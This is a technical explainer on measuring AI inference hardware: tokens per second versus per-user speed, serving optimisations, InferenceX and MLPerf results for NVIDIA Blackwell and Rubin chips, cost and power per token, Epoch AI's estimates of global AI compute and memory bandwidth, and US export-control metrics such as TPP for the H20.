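Throughput is the number of tokens per second a system produces for all users combined, and interactivity is the number each user receives. In the simplest version of the model, adding users raises throughput without lowering interactivity until the system reaches the crossover. For example, an H100 in this model gives each user 48 tokens per second whether it serves one user or 200.

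On real systems interactivity starts to fall much sooner. NVIDIA's *Performance* gives results for Llama 3.3 70B with different numbers of simultaneous requests:

| Simultaneous requests | Wait for first token (seconds) | Tokens per second for each active user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 54 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 46 | 218 |
| 25 | 0.7 | 26 | 623 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 17 | 814 |
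| 100 | 8.0 | 11 | 917 |
| 250 | 88.6 | 11 | 920 |

As simultaneous requests increase from one to 50, total tokens per second rise sixteenfold, while each user's speed falls by two-thirds. Replies slow down because each user's cache adds reading time and new prompts interrupt replies already in progress. The system reaches capacity somewhere between 50 and 100 requests. The final figures imply that it was writing about 85 replies at a time while the other requests waited in a queue.

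NVIDIA lists several kinds of chip for these tests without saying which produced this table, so the table is only a rough check on the formula. Elsewhere NVIDIA mentions a set-up with two H100s and 8-bit numbers. If that set-up produced the table, the formula gives a maximum of 96 tokens per second for one user, and the measured speed was 56 per cent of that.

An operator who wants to give each user more than 48 tokens per second can split the model over several H100s, so that each chip reads only its own part. Eight H100s have a combined bandwidth of 27 TB/s, enough in theory for 383 tokens per second. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer, and other delays that were once negligible become significant.

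SemiAnalysis shows how large those delays can get. Eight B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s, and GLM-5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, needs to read about 21 GB per token in 4-bit format. At that bandwidth, one user should get about 3,000 tokens per second, but the best result from conventional software was 256, on short prompts.

Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs in sequence, and the chip loses time starting and finishing each one. Memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but the delay before the first byte arrives hasn't improved. TileRT, which is newer software, compiles all of decode into one program that runs continuously. On eight B200s it reached 494 tokens per second, even though it used 8-bit numbers and so had twice as much data to read as with 4-bit numbers, but it could serve only one request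 at a time.

"Tokens per second" is therefore a curve, and a single figure means little unless the reader also knows the interactivity, the context length and whether prompt tokens count. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's throughput from 5,900 to 200. AI companies charge more for faster output. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe a "fast mode" that Anthropic introduced for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, which was about 2.5 times as fast and cost 6 to 12 times as much. They argue that it didn't need new hardware, since an operator can get that speed by choosing a different point on the curve.

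### Getting more tokens from the same FLOP/s

Most ways to raise throughput on an existing chip either reduce the data it reads from memory or use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

**Larger batches** let each read of the parameters serve more users. *SARATHI* found that, for everything except attention, adding a user to a decode batch took almost no extra time. This method requires enough users to fill the batch, and it stops working when the memory is full or when reading the caches takes most of the time.

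**Mixture-of-experts models** cut the arithmetic per token and, for one user, the reading as well. In a large batch, though, different users' tokens need different blocks, or experts. If each token uses k of E experts at random, the share of experts that a batch of B users needs is

1 − (1 − k/E)^B

Liu calculates that if a model uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, generating a token for one user takes 3 per cent of the experts, but generating one for each of 64 users takes 87 per cent. The chips then read nearly the whole model but use each expert for only two or three tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 18 times as many parameters as it activates, the crossover rises from 295 users to about 5,400.

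Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips and serve a very large batch. Patel and colleagues explain that with 32 chips, each chip reads only about 21 billion of DeepSeek R1's 670 billion parameters, and together the chips read a single copy of the model. This arrangement creates heavy network traffic, and in small batches some chips are overloaded while others are underused.

**Separate chips for prefill and decode** stop the two phases from interfering with each other. When they share chips, a long prompt can delay other users' replies. Separation also lets operators choose the batch size and layout that suit each phase, but they have to move the cache between the two pools of chips. For an 8,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model, the cache takes up 1.3 GB, and moving it over a typical data-centre link takes 13 to 26 milliseconds. Separation also requires good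 software. On AMD's MI355X chips, Patel and colleagues found that it helped only with large batches and low interactivity, probably because the code was poorly optimised.

Chip designers can also build different hardware for each phase. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with plenty of arithmetic and relatively little bandwidth, which *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) called a game changer. *SPAD* (2025) modelled a prefill chip and a decode chip and found conditions in which each did worse than an H100. The prefill chip could be slower on very short prompts, which don't reuse each parameter enough, and it had less room for the cache that long prompts need. The decode chip was slower with 256 users, when arithmetic speed mattered again. An operator who buys specialised chips also has to guess the future ratio of prefill to decode, whereas one with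 general-purpose chips can reassign them in software.

**Speculative decoding** uses idle arithmetic capacity to produce more tokens each time the chip reads the large model's parameters. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one. Suppose the small model guesses three tokens and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right if those before it were. The large model then produces an average of 2.5 tokens per pass while reading its parameters only once. Some developers instead build the guessing into the large model, a method they call multi-token prediction. Patel and colleagues found that this had no significant effect on DeepSeek R1's accuracy.

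The method helps less when the chip has little spare computing capacity. Checking three guesses means processing four positions per user, so arithmetic replaces memory as the limit on an H100 at 74 users instead of 295. Mixture-of-experts models also benefit less, because the guessed tokens may need experts that the chip wouldn't otherwise have read. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, four tokens need about 30 different experts on average.

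**Smaller number formats** free up memory and reduce how much data the chip has to read. In 4-bit format the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, so an H100 could write up to 96 tokens per second for one user. It would also have 45 GB free for the cache instead of 10, which may matter more than the extra speed. But rounding can make the answers worse. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly lower with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They warn that the test is too easy to show much and that users may see a bigger difference.

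Buyers can't count on a faster number format to deliver its rated gain. Blackwell Ultra, the newer version of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, is rated at the same bandwidth and 8-bit speed as the original and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed. In Patel and colleagues' tests, it was up to 1.5 times as fast as the original with 8-bit numbers but only 1.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. They suspect the software wasn't ready yet.

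### When FLOP/s is the right guide

FLOP/s is still the better guide for work that processes many tokens at once, most clearly training. Developers train on large batches of text whose tokens are all known in advance, so a chip can use each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens. Training runs still lose time to network delays, breakdowns and poorly optimized software, but reading the parameters is seldom the main problem.

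Arithmetic speed is the main limit on prefill when the prompt has more than about 300 tokens. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) found that more arithmetic speed helped prefill significantly but barely helped decode. Raising memory bandwidth from 800 to 2,000 GB per second shortened prefill by 14.3 per cent, and a further increase to 3,200 shortened it by only another 3.5 per cent. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3 moves about 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill, but that sparsity is pushing prefill towards being limited by memory bandwidth.

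Decode comes closer to the arithmetic limit when contexts are short and batches are large. NVIDIA reported that eight H200s produced up to 34,988 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B in MLPerf's April 2025 round. That is about 4,400 per chip, which is more than 60 times what the formula gives for one user and 31 per cent of the arithmetic limit.

How much FLOP/s matters to an AI service thus depends on what its customers use it for. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that they spend almost all their time in decode, where bandwidth and room for the cache set the speed. Epoch AI uses the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips as a rough proxy for the capacity to serve models. Coding agents read far more than they write, which makes arithmetic speed more important, but most of what they read is text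 the model has already processed. In the SemiAnalysis test with the 140,000-token inputs, a perfect cache would eliminate 99.2 per cent of the median request's prefill, leaving about 1,100 new tokens to process.

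## How fast tokens per chip, per watt and per dollar are rising

A chip's token output depends on memory, networks and software as well as arithmetic, so it can grow much faster than its FLOP/s. The most detailed public record of that growth is InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched as InferenceMAX and updates continuously.

### How InferenceX works

SemiAnalysis loads a freely downloadable model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K3, onto a group of chips and measures how quickly the chips answer requests. It repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous users and different ways of dividing the model among the chips. The best results form a curve of throughput against interactivity for each type of chip. Serving software changes almost weekly, so SemiAnalysis keeps rerunning the tests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the operation at more than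 1,000 chips and about 2 megawatts.

The older tests use requests of fixed length: 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, 8,000 in and 1,000 out, or 1,000 in and 8,000 out. The text is random and the chips can't reuse earlier work, so Patel and colleagues expect real services to perform at least as well. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, the test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, including the pauses while an agent runs other software. Its median request has about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026).

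To work out costs, SemiAnalysis estimates what each chip costs its owner per hour, including the purchase, the electricity and the data centre. Ibarra and colleagues put this at $1.84 for a GB200, $2.36 for a GB300 and $3.57 for a Rubin chip. The cost of tokens follows directly:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × hourly cost per chip ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

A GB300 that produces 1,000 tokens per second makes a million tokens for about 66 cents. A Rubin chip costs 51 per cent more per hour, so it has to be 51 per cent faster to match the GB300's cost per token. These costs are for chips that are never idle. If a chip is busy only half the time, its tokens cost twice as much.

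For power, SemiAnalysis divides tokens per second by the electricity supply that the operator has to set aside for the whole system, including cooling.

### From the H100 to the GB300

NVIDIA sells its Blackwell chips in servers of eight (the B200 and the newer B300) and racks of 72 (the GB200 and GB300). In February 2026 Patel and colleagues found that GB300s produced up to 65 times as many tokens per chip as H100s, with both using 8-bit numbers. The GB300's rated 8-bit speed is only about 2.3 times the H100's, and its rated memory bandwidth about 2.4 times. The H100s were a reasonably strong baseline, with separate chips for prefill and decode, experts spread over many chips, and multi-token prediction.

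The words "up to" are important because the ratio depends on how fast each user receives tokens. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. The ratio grows because the H100's output per chip falls much sooner than Blackwell's as the speed per user rises. Memory capacity probably contributes too. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, less than the 670 GB that DeepSeek R1 takes up in 8-bit format, so the model has to be split across at least two servers, which communicate over a slower network.

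Comparing the GB200 with the B200 is a cleaner test of how much that network matters, because they belong to the same generation and their 16-bit ratings differ by only 11 per cent. A GB200 can exchange data at 900 GB per second with the other 71 chips in its rack, but a B200 can do so only with the other seven in its server. The B200's connection to chips outside its server runs at 50 to 100 GB per second.

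The GB200's advantage over the B200 depends on how fast each user receives tokens, which FLOP/s ratings can't show. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130, it produced barely more, and its tokens cost more. At the higher speed, batches are small enough for eight chips to handle, so the operator gains little from linking 72.

Higher bandwidth, 4-bit numbers and a larger network roughly account for Blackwell's lead over the H100 at ordinary speeds. With 4-bit numbers on the newer chips, the largest lead was 100-fold per chip and 65-fold per dollar, which implies that a Blackwell chip costs about 1.5 times as much per hour as an H100. The 9.7-fold lead per dollar at 40 tokens per second is therefore about 15-fold per chip. Multiplying the 2.4-fold increase in bandwidth by two, for reading 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones,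 and by three, for the larger network, gives about 14. This calculation is rough, partly because the network comparison was at 60 tokens per second, not 40. Still, it suggests that much of the gain came from changes that chip makers and developers can't easily repeat, such as going from groups of eight chips to groups of 72.

### Gains from software alone

Operators can also get more tokens from chips they already own. Between October 2025 and February 2026, B200s running SGLang, a free serving program, doubled their throughput at some speeds, according to Patel and colleagues. AMD's chips almost doubled their throughput on DeepSeek R1 in less than two months, and the GB200's maximum throughput rose by 20 per cent in just over a month. In one configuration, turning on multi-token prediction cut the cost of a million tokens from 25.1 cents to 5.7 cents.

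Improvements of this size are comparable to those from a new chip. In v6.0 of the industry benchmark MLPerf Inference, NVIDIA reported a 2.7-fold gain from software on the same hardware, while AMD reported a 3.1-fold gain from a new generation of chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that the two figures measure different things and that each company highlights the tests that suit it.

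Gains from better-tuned software eventually run out, however. The H200 showed no improvement in four months of InferenceX tests, because its software was already close to the hardware's limit. The B200 may be approaching the same point. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), by the software company doubleAI, reports that the company's serving program reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used free one. doubleAI estimates that the program came within about 10 per cent of the most a B200 could produce with 64 to 256 simultaneous agents. These are the company's own results for its own product, on one model and four chips. If the estimate is right, further large gains on that model would have to come from methods that change the limit, such as smaller number formats or better guessing of future tokens.

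InferenceX has affected the pace of improvement. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to serving software whose developers used AgentX as their target. They expect most of these changes to help real customers too, which seems plausible because the test is built from real sessions. But when developers optimise for a benchmark, its scores can improve faster than the services it represents.

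### The tenfold claim for Rubin

In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company, published the first speed tests of a Rubin rack. NVIDIA's charts of the results highlighted a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt over the GB200. Ibarra and colleagues showed how much of this came from the choice of baseline. The GB200 figures dated from 2025, when its software was immature, and the comparison used the speed at which the gap was widest. They therefore compared Rubin with their own July 2026 results for the GB300:

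| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's lead per megawatt over the 2025 GB200 | Rubin's lead per megawatt over the July 2026 GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | under 3 times at low speeds | about 2 times |
| 150 | about 10 times | between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 | about 6 times | about 4 times |
| 300 | GB200 can't run this fast | 5.4 times |
| 350 | GB200 can't run this fast | GB300 can't run this fast |

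The 5.4-fold lead has the same weakness as the H100 comparison, because it is measured at 300 tokens per second, close to the GB300's top speed. From 350 tokens per second onwards, no ratio can be calculated because Rubin reaches those speeds and the older chips don't.

The 2025 baseline has some merit because it compares both chips early in their lives, and Rubin's software will presumably improve as Blackwell's did. But a buyer in July 2026 could have chosen a GB300 with July 2026 software, so the figures of two to four times are more relevant to them.

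Rubin's lead over the GB300 also depends on the denominator. At 300 tokens per second, it was 5.4 times per megawatt and 5 times per dollar. Given the hourly costs above, the per-dollar figure implies a lead of about 7.6 times per chip. The per-chip lead is larger because each Rubin chip uses more power and costs more.

By the same conversion, Rubin's twofold lead over the GB300 per megawatt at ordinary speeds becomes roughly 2.8 times per chip. That is also its advantage in memory bandwidth, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Its advantage in rated 4-bit speed is somewhat larger, at 3.3 times, since vLLM (2026) gives Rubin five times the GB200's rating and the GB300 has 1.5 times. Both generations link 72 chips, so the network contributed less to the gain than it did between the H100 and GB300. The bandwidth ratio alone would have predicted the gain at ordinary speeds quite well.

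These numbers are provisional because SemiAnalysis hadn't verified CoreWeave's measurements, which came from a pre-production rack. The test also used an old model and short prompts. Ibarra and colleagues expected Rubin to do better on larger models and long agent sessions, where its extra memory would help more.

### Later results for Rubin

Results since July do show larger gains on agent work, but NVIDIA helped to produce all of those below.

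| Published in 2026 | Test | Rubin's reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| August, by NVIDIA | AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against the GB300 | up to 30 times per megawatt |
| October, by vLLM and partners including NVIDIA | AgentX, against the GB200 | 7.8 times per chip |
| October, by vLLM and partners including NVIDIA | MLPerf test of a model that reads images and text, against the GB300 | up to 3.7 times the throughput |
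| November, by NVIDIA | MLPerf Endpoints with Kimi K3, against the GB300 | 11 times per kilowatt |

The 30-fold figure comes from an NVIDIA post, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), which described the figure as pending review by SemiAnalysis. The post also claimed that tokens cost up to 35 times less. Ibarra and colleagues had found that Rubin's lead was smaller per dollar than per megawatt, the opposite of NVIDIA's pattern. NVIDIA may have taken its two maximums from different speeds or used different costs.

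MLPerf provides a partial check because MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it, reviews companies' submissions. The first Rubin entries appeared in the v6.1 round of MLPerf Inference in September 2026 (Schilling, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*). That round added tests of agents on local "edge" hardware and of models that look up documents before answering (Digital Matters, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026).

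A separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, covers agents on data-centre hardware and published its first full results in November. It uses coding sessions and office tasks whose context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. NVIDIA (2026) chose one result for each chip with a speed of at least 50 tokens per second per user. The last three rows below are calculated from NVIDIA's figures and, for the cost, SemiAnalysis' hourly estimates.

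| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.77 | $14.24 |

On these figures, Rubin leads by 11 times per kilowatt, 19 times per dollar and 28 times per chip. However, the GB300 system was handling only one request per chip, while the Rubin system was handling 32. One reason may be that the test's speed requirement includes the wait for the first token, which grows quickly when many users send long prompts. Another may be that NVIDIA's engineers tuned the Rubin entry more thoroughly. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but that doesn't show it is the best a GB300 can do. The Rubin result was still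 awaiting verification when NVIDIA published the comparison.

Rubin's gains are much smaller in training than in running agents. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the performance in training, and a gain of more than ten times per watt for agents. NVIDIA rates Rubin's 4-bit training speed at about 2.3 times the GB300's rated speed, so FLOP/s predicted the training result reasonably well but the agent result badly.

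In April 2025 the best MLPerf score on Llama 2 70B was 3.3 times the best of a year before, and the median score had doubled, according to an MLCommons announcement on Business Wire. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reported that six months later the best systems were up to 50 per cent faster again in some scenarios. These scores are for whole systems, so some of the growth may come from companies entering systems with more chips, such as AMD's largest entry in September 2026, which had 512.

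### The case for cost per token and tokens per watt

NVIDIA argues that buyers should judge AI hardware by these measures instead of FLOP/s. A data centre can draw only a fixed amount of power from the grid, so tokens per megawatt determine how many tokens it can sell. Koparkar writes in the August post that cost per token determines the profit on each sale. In a post about AgentX, NVIDIA adds that a benchmark should count only the throughput a site can deliver while keeping users reasonably happy.

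Much of this argument is persuasive. Cost per token reflects the network, the memory, the software and the price of the chip, all of which FLOP/s leaves out. Tokens are also close to what customers pay for. Patel and colleagues used cost per token to estimate that Crusoe, a cloud company, spends at most $2.96 to produce a million output tokens of DeepSeek R1, which it sells for $5.40. The estimate assumes that Crusoe uses H200s or better and that they are never idle.

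Tokens per watt is a narrower measure than tokens per dollar, because electricity is a small part of the cost. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Rubin system above would use about 32 cents of electricity per chip per hour, or 9 per cent of SemiAnalysis' estimate of the total cost. For the GB300, the share is 5 per cent. An operator who can get more power therefore has little reason to put tokens per watt ahead of cost per token. Tokens per watt matters most to an operator who has money and chips but can't get more power from the grid.

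NVIDIA has a commercial interest in both arguments. Its new chips cost more per hour than its old ones, but buyers who look at cost per token will mind that less. A large gain per watt also gives owners of full data centres a reason to replace chips that still work. NVIDIA also tends to publicise the most favourable part of the curve. It headlined *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data* with a claim of "up to 50x Better Performance and 35x Lower Costs" from Blackwell Ultra, whereas Patel and colleagues had found a gain of 9.7 times per dollar at 40 tokens per second per user.

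NVIDIA's chips don't always deliver the most tokens per dollar, however. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) tested Google's TPUv7 chip on AgentX. Running the model GLM-5.2, with all chips using 8-bit numbers, it delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as NVIDIA's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. According to Faisal, Amazon submitted preliminary results in late November in which its Trainium3 chip delivered up to 2.28 times as many tokens per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, though the comparison didn't include NVIDIA's Rubin.

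### How the numbers can mislead

The speed each user gets can change a benchmark result by more than a generation of hardware does. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two Rubin results from MLPerf Endpoints. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for a reply to start. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, and each user got 161, nearly always after a wait of less than 0.2 seconds. The first total is 61 times the second. The paper recommends comparing systems by "goodput" per dollar, which counts only work delivered at an acceptable speed. Buyers still have to decide what speed is acceptable, and the answer is different for a voice assistant and an agent that works overnight.

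Analysts also count tokens and chips in different ways. When a system uses separate chips for prefill and decode, InferenceX divides the system's output tokens by the number of decode chips only. doubleAI calculates that this makes such systems look 1.4 to 2.5 times as productive as they would if every chip were counted. For agents, whether analysts count input tokens matters even more. The median AgentX request has about 320 times as many tokens in total as in the reply, and the chips can reuse stored work for most of the input.

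The easiest way to produce more tokens is to switch to a smaller model. Under the bandwidth formula, an H100 can generate at most 48 tokens per second for one user with a 70-billion-parameter model in 8-bit format, and at most 419 with an 8-billion-parameter model. An operator who switched would get nearly nine times as many tokens from the same chip, a larger gain than Rubin's over the GB300 in any of the July comparisons, and the cost per token would fall by the same factor. Customers would benefit only if the smaller model could do their work. Comparisons over time are therefore most informative when the model stays the same, as in the Llama 2 70B scores. But operators keep moving to newer models, so such comparisons gradually become less representative of what people use.

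The same model can give worse answers if an operator serves it differently. Shan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's chips produced cheaper tokens than the TPUv7 on GLM-5.2 when the NVIDIA chips used 4-bit numbers, at some loss of quality. On Qwen3.5, another open model, the TPUv7 using 8-bit numbers was about level with NVIDIA's GB300 using 4-bit numbers, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the number format.

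InferenceX now checks the accuracy of every result it publishes, and MLPerf Endpoints compares agents' actions with reference answers. Customers of commercial services have less protection. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 services offering six open models on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents, and 24 scored significantly below Artificial Analysis' own copy of the same model. To save time and money, companies round a model's parameters, cap the length of replies or rewrite the software, and some introduce bugs. A service's low cost per token can therefore come partly from changes that make its answers worse.

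## Counting the AI capacity of a country or the world

Estimates of how much AI hardware a country or the world has usually start from FLOP/s, because adding up rated FLOP/s requires only a sales estimate and a datasheet for each type of chip. To add up the tokens that millions of different chips could produce, an analyst also has to choose a model, a context length and a speed for each user.

### H100-equivalents

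Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate how many chips of each type are sold every quarter. It then converts them to a common unit:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 139,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2024, with a plausible range from 107,000 to 182,000. An H20 is rated at 296 trillion operations per second and an H100 at 1,979 trillion, so each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. The quarter's sales come to about 20,800 H100-equivalents.

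The table compares this unit with memory bandwidth. The first column of figures is based on Epoch's sales data and the second on the makers' specifications.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| NVIDIA H800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.49 |

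The number format affects the result. Google's older TPU v4 is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so it counts as 0.14 of an H100, but it would count as 0.28 if Epoch compared 16-bit speeds instead. Some of the 8-bit ratings, including the A100's, are for whole-number arithmetic, so they aren't strictly FLOP/s.

By this measure, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. NVIDIA's chips make up over 60 per cent of the total, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, this capacity tripled in 2025.

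Sales of computing power are now growing more slowly than the total stock, which has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If sales keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will gradually fall to the same rate. Over three years, capacity would multiply by 36 at 3.3-fold a year, but by only 16 at 2.5-fold.

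Epoch AI also uses customs records and production data to estimate where the chips end up. Its *AI chips* puts 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. It also estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A company can rent chips in another country over the internet, so a country's share of the hardware may differ from its share of the use.

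### Total memory bandwidth

H100-equivalents don't reflect memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip generates tokens, so Epoch AI also publishes a total for bandwidth. It puts the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million TB/s, equal to that of 21 million H100s. This total has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than rated computing speed.

The H200 explains part of the difference, because replacing H100s with H200s raises only the bandwidth total. The switch is hard to date because NVIDIA's financial reports combine the two chips. Epoch AI modelled it as an S-shaped curve fitted to press reports and company statements. In this model, H200s made up about 5 per cent of shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 55 per cent in the fourth and 85 per cent in early 2025. When Epoch varied its assumptions about which versions of each chip had sold, the growth estimate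 ranged from 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

The totals for computing speed and memory bandwidth can differ widely for the same chips. By Epoch's estimates, NVIDIA sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024. In computing speed, they equal 144,000 H100s, about 5 per cent of the total for the H100s and H200s NVIDIA sold that year. In memory bandwidth, they equal 1.15 million H100s, between 30 and 43 per cent of the total for that year's H100s and H200s, depending on the mix of the two. Someone estimating how much the H20 added to China's capacity for training models should use the first comparison, while the second is closer to what it added for running them.

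Neither total covers smaller chip makers such as Groq and Cerebras. Epoch's bandwidth figure also counts chips when they ship, so it includes some that wait months for a data centre and others that have since worn out. Neither total accounts for how much data a chip can store or how fast it can communicate with other chips. The H800, for example, is an H100 with slower connections to other chips, but both totals count the two the same. A GB200 rack and a GB300 rack both have 576 TB/s of bandwidth, but the GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory and the GB300 rack has 20.7 TB.

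### Total Processing Performance and the H20

The US government also had to choose a measure when it decided which chips China could buy. Its export rules use Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The rules use dense speeds, and if a chip's score varies by number format, the highest score counts.

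TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which cancels the usual speed gain from shorter numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 bits (989 × 16) or 8 bits (1,979 × 8), so NVIDIA can't change the score by quoting a different format. For most chips, TPP is roughly proportional to the H100-equivalent. The H20 scores 2,368, or 15 per cent of the H100's score.

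NVIDIA has repeatedly designed chips around these rules. The first version, in October 2022, restricted chips that had both a high arithmetic score and fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections. A year later the government dropped the condition about connections, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Some chips with lower scores also needed one if their performance was high for their area. NVIDIA then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits and gave it faster memory than the H100.

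For one user, the two chips take almost the same time to answer a request. Take the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, with a 2,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Reading the prompt (seconds) | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Writing the reply (seconds) | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Total (seconds) | 4.3 | 4.4 |

These are theoretical minimum times, and the comparison favours the H20 because it involves a single user. With large batches or long prompts, arithmetic speed becomes the limit and the H100 can be almost seven times as fast. It has a similar advantage in training. But under a rule based only on TPP, the H20 counts as a weak chip for every purpose.

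In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. The government began allowing H20 sales again later that year. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for more powerful chips case by case, provided they have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second. According to Epoch AI, the rule also caps H200 exports to China at half of the chip's cumulative US sales.

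The bandwidth limit prevents a workaround that wouldn't change a chip's TPP. Without the limit, NVIDIA could have given the H200 the B200's memory, and the chip could have generated up to two-thirds more tokens per second for a single user.

### From chips to tokens

An analyst with totals for both arithmetic and bandwidth can estimate how many tokens the world could produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) made this estimate for the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's rated AI computing speed. It assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, in racks of 72 chips, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second.

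Suppose a GB200 rack handles B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request. Reading and writing the cache takes another 0.5 milliseconds per request, and the rack spends 869 milliseconds reading the parameters once for each output token, however many requests it is handling. Serving software can process new prompts while the chips wait for memory, so the whole batch takes the longer of

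1.5B milliseconds and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The crossover from memory to arithmetic is therefore at 869 requests. With 25,000-token inputs, it falls to only 130.

Epoch then compared the formula with 111 InferenceX tests of a similar model, Kimi K2.5. The best fit had chips reaching 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. After this correction, a GB200 rack's estimated output fell from more than 600,000 tokens per second to about 400,000. For all the chips together, the estimates were:

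| Input per request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

So the same chips could produce 40 times as many tokens with short inputs as with long ones, and running a different model would also change the total.

### The Inference Performance Index

The formula in *Is a compute crunch coming?* accounts for time lost to communication between chips only indirectly, through its low figure for bandwidth. That figure is a single average, so it can't show that some chips are much better connected than others. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch that combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how much work each chip can do on a fixed set of agent tasks and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

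The index greatly changes the relative value of chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also scores 1.9 times as high on the index as a B300 in an eight-chip server, although their H100-equivalents are nearly the same because they have the same kind of processor.

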